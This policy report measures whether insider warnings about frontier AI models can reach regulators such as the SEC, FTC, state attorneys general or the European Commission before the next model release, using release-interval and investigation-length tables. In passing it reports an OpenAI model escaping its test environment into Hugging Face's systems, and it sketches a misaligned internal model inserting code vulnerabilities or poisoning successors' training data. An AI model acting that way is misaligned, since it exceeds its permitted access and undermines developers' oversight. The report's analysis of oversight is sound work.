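# Regulatory investigation times and frontier AI release cycles

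## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available when its developer releases it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, release new ones every few weeks or months. Regulatory investigations take much longer. In fiscal year 2020, the average investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lasted 24.1 months, according to *SEC Enforcement Releases Its Annual Report* (2020), a summary of the agency's figures by the law firm Foley Hoag.

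OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a first group of customers on June 26, 2026, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. It had shipped GPT-6 Astra by October 12, when Koch (2026) criticised the company's safety record in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, so the two releases were at most 108 days apart. An SEC investigation of average length that opened on the day Sol appeared would finish in the summer of 2028. At the same pace, OpenAI would have shipped six newer models by then.

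Employees tend to see a dangerous model before anyone outside the company does. An insider warning is a report of danger or wrongdoing from someone with non-public knowledge of a developer, such as an employee, a contractor or a departing researcher. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaints that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Better legal protection would address these complaints, but it would not make officials act faster, so a fully protected employee's warning could still take effect only after the model is released. The question is therefore whether a warning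 can reach an official with power to act, and change what the developer does with the model, in time to matter.

### Where a release can still change

A release decision is a developer's choice to launch, delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Developers make this choice several times for the same model, at stages that overlap.

The earliest opportunity comes at the end of training, when the developer has a finished set of weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and no customers using the model. The developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or shelve it at little commercial cost. Few people outside the company know that the model exists.

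Safety testing comes next, though some of it starts during training. Testers try to make the model do harmful things and measure how well the safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses before launch. Roytburg and Nolan add that the company spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own system and planned two more weeks of testing by people. A bad result can still delay a launch, and the testers may well become insiders with something to report.

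Many developers then use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after reviewing the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, lists this review separately. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the new review before wider internal use as an agent took 24 hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use, because long tasks on networked machines were hard to reproduce in a test. An insider may therefore see the clearest evidence only after colleagues have started relying on the model.

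Internal deployment can also be dangerous in itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on models that do privileged work inside a laboratory: AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's infrastructure. A misaligned model in that position could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors. A warning about that danger has to arrive before staff start using the model, not just before its public launch. Outside oversight of internal use is limited. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not specify what the developer must disclose about the deployment. A model could also enter internal use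 and be released to customers between two quarterly summaries.

In a limited preview, the developer gives the model to selected outsiders before general release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request, sharing customers' names with officials and receiving their feedback, and it expected general release within weeks. Few customers depend on a model at this point, so the developer can restrict it or postpone the wider launch without much disruption. After general release, anyone can sign up, and restricting the model takes something away from people who are using it.

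Withdrawal is the last opportunity, and it exists only for some models. Most American frontier models are hosted, which means customers use them through servers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can switch off access, as Anthropic did with two of its top models in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gets a complete copy that will still work after the developer takes down the download page. The last useful day for a warning about such a model is therefore the day before publication. A later warning about a hosted model still has some value, although withdrawal does not undo what users have already done with it.

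### Where an insider can take a warning

The SEC protects investors by bringing cases against companies and individuals for fraud and other misconduct in the securities markets. An AI insider might go to the agency with evidence that a developer misled its investors about a model's safety. The SEC also pays whistleblowers for useful information, and it awarded about $60 million to 48 of them in fiscal year 2025 (SEC, 2026).

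The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is the natural place to report that a company's public claims about safety are false. By late September 2026 it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). People who report wrongdoing to the FTC have less legal protection than those who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On October 9, three members of Congress introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under FTC jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

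State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the US states and enforce state consumer-protection law. An insider might choose one whose state has a law that fits the problem, such as California, where the attorney general enforces SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk reaches a catastrophic threshold, which they put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They write that most other states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York the exception.

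The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. An insider might report to it because the Act makes some safety work a legal duty. The Commission opened a dedicated reporting channel at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes the channel as open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Insiders can report anonymously in any official EU language.

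None of these four authorities was created to approve AI models. A developer does not need a certificate from any of them before it launches, and an official who thinks a model is dangerous has to find a rule that the company has broken. An insider's report is therefore more useful if it helps identify a broken rule. A report that a model helps people break into computer systems describes a danger, but it becomes a case for the SEC or the FTC only if the company told investors or customers something different.

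Sayidali and colleagues give an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body, it is unclear whether current US law would have protected that employee, because protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. They favour a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would cover disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger even where no one has broken a law. The bill would make reporting safer, but it would not by itself give the receiving agency power over a release.

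The European route fits safety warnings better. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* lists providers' duties, which for the most advanced models include evaluating the model and assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A developer that skips the evaluation may therefore be in breach even if it has not lied to anyone. The Commission enforces these duties but does not issue launch permits. The nearest thing to approval in the United States is a voluntary arrangement outside all four authorities. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies may give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days.

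### What a warning might achieve

A warning might change the release it concerns, change a later release, or lead to punishment for past conduct. The SEC's record has examples of each, though none involve AI. Avakian's *SEC Division of Enforcement 2020 Annual Report* describes an emergency action in October 2019 against the messaging company Telegram, in which a court changed the launch in question by barring delivery of digital tokens that Telegram had already sold to investors. In other cases the agency required companies to hire compliance consultants or accept monitors, which affects what they do next. It also obtained $1.09 billion in penalties in the year the report covers, mostly for conduct long past.

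The Telegram case gives only limited encouragement to an agency that wants to block an AI launch. The SEC claimed that the tokens were securities sold without registration, so stopping their delivery stopped the alleged offence itself. Launching an AI model is not in itself an offence under US securities or consumer law, so the agency would have to show a court within days or weeks that the launch was part of some other violation.

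An insider's warning arrives in time if it can still change the release it concerns. The change could be a delay, a restriction on who may use the model, an added safeguard or a withdrawal. This report counts fines and new safety procedures for the next model separately, though they may still be valuable. Avakian calls holding individuals accountable one of the most effective ways of deterring misconduct, and a developer that expects a penalty may test its next model more carefully. But a penalty in 2028 does not help people whom a model harms in 2026, and counting it as a success would obscure whether the warning came in time.

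### Counting the days

The *warning window* is the number of days between when an insider could know of a problem and the release it concerns. The *response time* is the number of days from the insider's decision to report until an authority's action takes effect. The *release interval* is the number of days between one developer's successive frontier releases. A warning can change the release it concerns if the response time is no longer than what remains of the warning window when the insider decides to report. If the response takes longer, the release interval indicates how many newer models the developer will have released by the time the authority's action takes effect.

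The window and the response do not start on the same day. Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw 40 days before launch and spends two weeks raising it with managers and looking for a lawyer. An authority then has only 26 days of the 40-day window left. Such hesitation is reasonable. Koch, writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, which they dispute. Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers and are not neutral, but an employee deciding whether to speak can see the risk without knowing who was right.

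Once an insider has decided, the report passes through five steps, and the response time is the sum of the days they take.

1. **Decision to report.** The insider chooses an authority, gathers documents and files. The choice matters legally. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, whistleblower protections tend to apply only when the subject is an appropriate one and the person follows the established reporting protocol. A warning to the wrong office can cost both time and protection.

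2. **Intake.** Officials read the report and decide whether to pursue it. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025, or about 147 a day. Back in fiscal year 2020 it received roughly 23,650 and opened 1,181 inquiries and investigations, about one for every twenty, and some of those will have begun without a tip. An AI warning has to stand out in that pile to someone who may never have worked on AI.

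3. **Verification.** Officials establish whether the report is true. They may interview the insider, then demand documents or testimony. The FTC and many state attorneys general use a civil investigative demand for this, a compulsory request similar to a subpoena. With frontier models, much of the evidence sits in the developer's own test results and usage logs. An authority may also need technical staff who can tell a dangerous behaviour from an odd one.

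4. **Authorisation.** Someone with legal power agrees to act. At the SEC, enforcement staff recommend a case and the commissioners decide whether to bring it. For an asset freeze or an injunction the agency must also persuade a judge. In a few situations an authority can seek an interim measure, a temporary order that restrains conduct before the investigation is finished.

5. **Effect.** The developer does something different with the model. Opening an investigation does not meet this test, and neither does announcing one, unless the developer responds by changing the release.

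Between verification and effect, an ordinary investigation goes through formal demands for evidence, negotiation over what the company must hand over, and then a charge, a settlement or closure. Authorities can shorten some of these steps and occasionally skip them. Officials learned about GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI previewed its capabilities to them before launch, so they did not have to pick a tip out of a queue or work out whether an employee was telling the truth, as they would with an insider's warning.

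## How much time passes between frontier model releases

Since August 2025, OpenAI has released a new flagship model about every eight weeks and Anthropic about every ten. Google has gone much longer between flagships, though it released several smaller models in between. Other published counts measure different things, so they range from a new model every day and a half to a large advance every three and a half months. In the cases with published dates, the time an insider had to report a problem was shorter than the gap between releases.

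### Flagship releases since August 2025

The table below includes only models at the top of each developer's range. For OpenAI, these are the main numbered models. For Anthropic, they are the Opus line until June 2026 and the Fable line afterwards. For Google, they are the Pro line and then Gemini 4 Argon. Each date is the launch date or, if the developer ran a separate preview first, the date it released the model more widely.

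Most of the dates and all the scores come from the research group Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Its list ends on August 13, 2026, so the dates for later models come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026), Google's posts and Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2.

| Developer | Model | Released | Days since previous | Epoch score |
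|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | 98 | 149.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | 28 | 153.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 56 | 156.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 28 | 156.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 49 | 158.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 9, 2026 | 77 | 161.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 56 | – |
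| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 | 75 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | – | 144.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | 111 | 150.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 73 | 155.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | 70 | 155.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 | 157.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | 12 | 162.5 |
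| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | by Sep 3, 2026 | 86 or fewer | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 67 or more | – |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | – | 153.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 19, 2026 | 93 | 154.6 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 13, 2026 | 236 | – |

OpenAI's eight intervals are 28, 28, 49, 56, 56, 75, 77 and 98 days, with a median of 56 days.

The calculation for Anthropic lacks the exact release day of Fable 5.1. The model was out by September 3, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compared its scores with Astra's, and a day later Sriram (2026) described it as a recent release in *OpenAI launches its most powerful GPT 6 Astra AI*. Five of the seven intervals are known (12, 42, 70, 73 and 111 days), and the two on either side of Fable 5.1 must add up to 153 days. Whichever day Anthropic released it, the median is between 70 and 73 days.

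Google has only two intervals between releases, 93 and 236 days, with a midpoint of 164.5 days. Two intervals are too few to support a typical figure. The longer one occurred because Google cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported that Argon arrived "after months of delays".

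These medians depend on which releases are counted and how they are dated. GPT-5.3 Codex is a coding model, and leaving it out raises OpenAI's median to 75 days. Dating GPT-5.6 Sol from its limited preview on June 26 instead of its general release raises the median only to 60 days. The table leaves out four models because OpenAI sold them as cheaper companions to Astra. OpenAI released two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) lists the other two, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, as further releases before November.

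Counting only flagship models favors the authorities because it leaves out models that came close to the best available, which makes releases look less frequent. Google's cheaper Flash line is the clearest example. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on August 13, scored 157.1 on Epoch's index, 2.5 points above the Pro model that was still nominally Google's best. If the Flash models that matched or beat the Pro line are included, Google's median gap between releases falls to seven to nine weeks. Adding Sonnet 4.5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to Anthropic's list lowers its median to roughly six or seven weeks.

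OpenAI dates GPT-6 Astra to 69 days after the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. Press reports had put the gap at no more than 108 days. At the median gap of 56 days between releases, OpenAI would release about thirteen newer models during an average SEC investigation.

### Why published counts disagree

The shortest intervals between releases come from counting every model. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) found in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that the major laboratories together release about 20 models a month, or two every three days. That total includes small, cheap and specialised models from many companies, so it is a fair measure of how much a customer or journalist has to keep up with, but a poor guide to any one developer's pace.

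*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) limits its count to 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of that fall came from more companies releasing models, which shortens the industry's average gap even if no single company speeds up. The gaps at individual companies are much longer, though they have also shrunk. OpenAI's average fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29 over the same years.

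Even those are shorter than the medians above, and in Anthropic's case the reason appears to be that the count includes its mid-priced Sonnet models. Epoch lists six notable Anthropic releases between February 5 and June 30, 2026, two of them Sonnet models. The five gaps between these releases average exactly 29 days, which matches Segreto's figure. Without the two Sonnet models, the average over the same months is 41 days.

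Counting only large improvements gives the longest intervals. Tunguz looked for jumps of at least three points in the best available score on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and found a median of about 3.5 months between them. Tunguz (2026) reported elsewhere that the average frontier model stays the best for 41 days, which falls between the extremes. These figures can all be true because most releases add little and a few add a lot.

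The most useful measure for an insider's warning is the time between one developer's frontier releases, because the insider knows about one company's model and an authority that takes up the report will investigate that company. Google's releases, for example, do not affect whether an authority hears a warning from OpenAI's staff about OpenAI's next model in time.

There is a case for measuring the time between large steps instead. Point releases often build on the same underlying model, so a flaw in one may carry over to the next, and a remedy that arrives two releases late could still fix it. But general benchmark scores are a poor guide to danger. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Tunguz's method would not count Astra as a step. OpenAI nevertheless rated it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability,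 meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

So the 56-day and 70-day medians measure how quickly a warning goes out of date. The 3.5-month figure is better suited to the narrower question of whether a late remedy still applies to a model like the one that prompted it.

### How long an insider has before a release

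The warning window can be shorter or longer than the time between releases. Developers work on several models at once, so the window for one model can open well before the previous one ships. It can also open very late, if a problem only shows up in the final round of tests.

Developers rarely publish the dates needed to measure it. Four recent models have at least one dated event before release.

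| Model | Dated event before release | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Feb 24: Anthropic's staff start using an early version | Apr 7, to selected partners | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jun 26: first outside customers get a preview | Jul 9 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Aug 7: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability | Sep 3 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sep 30: Google announces limited testing | Oct 13 | 13 |

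The Mythos Preview dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The 42 days of internal use are the best available estimate of the window for a problem that staff notice while working with a model. That is about two-thirds of the 61 days between Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview. The window was longer for the people who trained the model, because they had it before February 24.

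The time between the discovery of Astra's cybersecurity problem and the model's launch is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations "over the past few days" that led the company to conclude, the night before publication, that it could not rule out the Critical level. Any evaluator who wanted to alert an official about the model's capabilities thus had about four weeks before launch, about half the 56 days between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. OpenAI published the finding itself, so a warning about it would have given officials no new information.

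A warning that the safeguards were inadequate would have been harder to send in time. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and stated that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched the model on September 3, so someone who learned of that judgement when the public did, and disagreed with it, had two days to send a warning. Someone closer to the tests may have seen what the judgement would be and had perhaps a week or two, but no published date confirms this.

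OpenAI needed 25 days, from August 7 to September 1, to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, with full access to the model and its own experts. An outside authority that received the same information on August 7 would have had 27 days to verify it, get authorisation and act, which would have been very hard for any agency without its own technical staff.

The two 13-day figures measure the time from a preview, when outsiders had limited access, to general release. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the first testers focused on cybersecurity defence and that wider access would follow once Google judged the model robust enough. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30 as "rolling out soon", and a second post by Kavukcuoglu opened it to everyone on October 13. Staff at both companies had known the models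 for longer, so 13 days is a minimum for them. For an outside tester who finds a problem during a preview, it may be close to all the time available before general release. Google had also publicly teased Gemini 4 on July 21, 84 days before general release, according to *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (Constellation Research, 2026), but knowing that a model is coming is of little use to anyone who has not tested it.

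Safety testing before a launch seems to take weeks, and the company can extend it. OpenAI reported "multiple weeks" of testing for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company had slowed the release to add safety testing. Without the delay, Astra's testing window would have been shorter, perhaps by a couple of weeks.

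Internal use adds witnesses, though a developer can control how fast their number grows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it, then a period of restricted deployment before Astra became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. During that period, only a small group could have noticed anything. OpenAI's monitoring also brings in people who did not run the test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

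Developers change models up to the last days before release, so an insider's warning may arrive on time but describe a version that no customer will use. Keverenge reported that OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 shortly before launch and believed some early reviewers had missed the improvements. An official who receives such a warning has to find out whether the problem remains in the final version, which takes more time and needs the developer's cooperation.

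The time for noticing problems with the next model may start before the current one is released. On August 28, six days before Astra's launch, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after pausing it for safety reasons. If that run contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, staff working on it had up to 81 days to notice a problem before the November release.

### Whether the pace is rising

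In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published the most direct evidence that AI development is speeding up. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributes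 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate of a twofold acceleration because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some acceleration still seems more likely than not, since almost all the versions of the analysis that METR reports show it, but the true factor could easily be 1.3 or 3.

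METR's measurements of time horizons support the same conclusion. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Segreto's figure from the summer was roughly every seven months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

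Epoch's index shows steadier progress. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024, and has risen by about 14 points a year since. Epoch fitted a straight line to the second period, with no further acceleration. None of the models it lists from June 9 to August 13 beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, although the trend line had risen to 164.5 by then. The data end before GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4, so they cannot rule out a jump in the autumn. One developer could also be speeding up even though the trend across all developers is a straight line, particularly if METR is right that the effect shrinks when METR includes the others.

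Faster progress has not so far meant shorter gaps between flagship releases. Tunguz found that the overall release rate was flat from November 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI's first four intervals in the table average 52.5 days, and its last four average 64. Anthropic's gaps shortened steadily until the government order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The two gaps after that average 76.5 days. Google's gap between flagships more than doubled.

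Safety work partly explains why OpenAI's releases slowed over the summer. The company temporarily slowed the pace of scaling, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It described the consequences as "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that is worried enough can evidently lengthen its own release interval faster than any authority could force it to.

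According to Segreto, the gaps may stop shrinking for a while because much of the earlier fall came from companies switching from rare, large launches to frequent small updates, which they can do only once. Another big reduction would need something new, such as shorter training runs or research that AI largely automates. METR's findings suggest that such automation may be under way at Anthropic, so the present interval of eight to ten weeks could be close to the longest that insiders will have.

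If intervals hold steady while capability grows faster, each release brings a bigger change, and officials have to assess more in the same number of days. METR's own assessment of Anthropic suggests how long that can take. It lasted 78 days, longer than Anthropic's median release interval, even though the company cooperated and METR had unusual access and technical staff. The accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this on November 5, 113 days later. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later.

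## How long SEC investigations take

In the years for which it published figures, the SEC took an average of about two years from opening a matter to filing charges. Cases about a company's accounts or its statements to investors took closer to three years. An insider's report that an AI developer had misled investors about safety would probably lead to one of these slower cases.

### From a tip to a charge

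Insiders can file a tip on the SEC's website or by post, but must file through a lawyer if they want to stay anonymous and still claim an award. Enforcement staff then screen the tip. Avakian wrote that they "quickly" triage every tip, complaint and referral, but gave no number of days. Staff triaged about 16,000 between mid-March and the end of September 2020, 71% more than in the same months of 2019, so they can evidently handle a surge.

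If SEC staff need more information to judge a tip, they open a matter under inquiry. *Division of Enforcement Should Document Its Procedures for Generating Public Reports* (2019), from Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes this as an informal investigation. Staff can skip this stage when they already know the case deserves a full investigation. When they do open an inquiry, the staff guideline has been to close it or convert it to a full investigation within 60 days. During an inquiry, the company can refuse to hand over documents because staff have no power to compel it.

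That power comes with a formal order of investigation, which allows named staff members to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. The enforcement director used to approve these orders, but in March 2025 the commissioners took back that authority, so staff had to persuade them before sending a first subpoena. Once they have the order, staff probably spend most of the two years collecting documents, arguing with the company's lawyers about what it must produce, and questioning witnesses.

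Before recommending charges, SEC staff usually send the target a Wells notice, which warns of their plan and lets the target argue against the charges in writing. In February 2026, the deadline for that response rose from two weeks to four, according to CFO Brew's *SEC to extend probe response timeline*. The agency also offers a meeting with staff, including a senior leader of the enforcement division, within four weeks of the written response. The change is part of the first update to the staff's enforcement manual since 2017. Margaret Ryan, who directed the division at the time, told Reuters that the longer period would let companies respond meaningfully.

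That seems fair to the companies and may stop some weak cases, but the two steps can now take 56 days, the same as OpenAI's median interval between flagship models. A full 60-day inquiry at the start brings the total to 116 days, not counting the time spent gathering evidence. The longest documented warning window among recent models was 42 days.

The commissioners then vote whether to bring the case, and if they approve it, the agency files it in federal court or as an administrative proceeding. The Dodd-Frank Act gives staff 180 days after a Wells notice to file or to tell their director that they will not. Staff can extend the deadline, and critics complain that some investigations stay open long after the Wells process ends.

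An insider can shorten parts of an investigation. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved staff significant time by explaining complicated transactions, identifying witnesses and documents, and helping prepare subpoenas. Someone who could explain a developer's safety tests to lawyers might be just as useful.

The SEC's whistleblower award rules encourage insiders to report early. In fiscal year 2025, the agency reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably. But the rules are poorly suited to warnings about an upcoming model release. An award is 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects, and only cases with sanctions above $1 million qualify, so an insider gets nothing if the warning leads a developer to postpone a model and pay no penalty.

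### What the averages measure

The SEC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, used to report the average time from opening a matter under inquiry or an investigation to the first enforcement action. The SEC's target was 20 months. Financial Advisor's *SEC Hiring Freeze Will Leave Just One Examiner Per 20 RIAs* gives the Inspector General's figures for 2012 to 2017, and ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019) gives those for 2018. The overall averages for later years come from law-firm summaries of the SEC's annual reports, with Sidley's *The 2019 SEC Enforcement Division Report* (2019) used for 2019 and Foley Hoag's summary for 2020. The figures in the column for financial fraud and disclosure cases come from NAPA's *SEC Enforcement Cases Down*.

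| Fiscal year | Average, all cases (months) | Average, financial fraud and disclosure cases (months) | Share filed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 21 | – | 53% to 64% |
| 2015–2016 | 24 | – | 53% to 64% |
| 2017 | 24 | – | 52% |
| 2018 | 25 | – | 49% |
| 2019 | 24 | 37 | – |
| 2020 | 24.1 | 34 | – |

The SEC aimed to file 65% of its first actions within two years but missed that target every year from 2012 to 2018.

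Some reports give a lower figure for 2020. CFO Dive reported that the average investigation had fallen to a five-year low of 21.6 months. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) gives the same number but calls it a "median average". The median was probably 21.6 months and the mean 24.1. A mean of 24.1 months would not have been a five-year low, since the 2019 figure was about the same, and a few very long investigations would pull the mean above the median. Avakian's summary of the year's results gives no overall duration to confirm this. The choice makes little difference here, because at its median pace OpenAI would release only one fewer flagship model in 21.6 months than in 24.1.

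A bigger problem is that the overall average includes Ponzi schemes and other continuing frauds, in which the SEC asks a court for an emergency order soon after it starts work. Sidley points out that these cases skew the average, and that the SEC acknowledged taking more than 36 months on average to investigate public companies. The 34 months for financial fraud and disclosure cases in 2020 is therefore the better guide to a case about what an AI developer told its investors. OpenAI would release about eighteen newer flagship models in that time.

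The average also leaves out time before and after the investigation. The count starts when staff open a matter, so it excludes any time a tip spends waiting for screening. It stops at the first charge, when a company that contests the case has not yet had to change anything. Avakian wrote that the SEC filed most of its actions as settlements, in which the charge and the remedy can arrive together, but it had to litigate all or part of more than 40% of its standalone cases in 2020. Litigation can take years. Among the court victories in the SEC's fiscal year 2025 results, reproduced by CLS Blue Sky Blog, the oldest case ran from a 2021 charge to a jury verdict in September 2025, and the newest ran from 2024 to August 2025.

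The average also excludes matters that the agency closed without charging anyone. Some may close within weeks, and others may take much longer. In 2023 the Inspector General found some improvement in the SEC's measures of timeliness, but recommended that the enforcement division review how promptly it processes matters under inquiry and closes investigations that it does not expect to lead to a case. Records now list that recommendation as closed.

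The SEC has not included an average duration in its annual results since fiscal year 2020, so the best available figures are six years old. The closest to a current figure is a remark in the 2025 results that fraud cases often need "up to two or more years". The agency had also dropped investigation speed as a formal goal. None of the twelve performance goals in its *Fiscal Year 2021 Congressional Budget Justification* covers the length of investigations, although one commits staff to answer written requests for guidance within 90 days.

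The SEC can move much faster. Its *Selected Division Enforcement Accomplishments* lists a case against Tesla's chief executive filed seven weeks after his misleading tweet about taking the company private. The agency charged Luckin Coffee less than nine months after the company's accounting fraud came to light, and BMW within 12 months of opening an investigation into its reported sales. The Tesla case was easier in one respect because the statement was public, so staff had to show that it was misleading but did not have to discover it. An AI case could be similar if a developer made a specific public claim about safety and an insider supplied the internal document that contradicted it. Even then, seven weeks is longer than the 42-day window for Mythos Preview.

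### The caseload in 2025 and 2026

The number of tips, complaints and referrals reaching the SEC rose by almost 19% in fiscal year 2025, to the record total of 53,753. About 27,000 were whistleblower tips, but the SEC attributes roughly 12,000 of those to two people, who had sent over 14,000 the previous year. So an AI insider is competing with something like 15,000 other whistleblower tips a year. Corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category that best fits a complaint about misleading safety claims, made up 11% of the 27,000.

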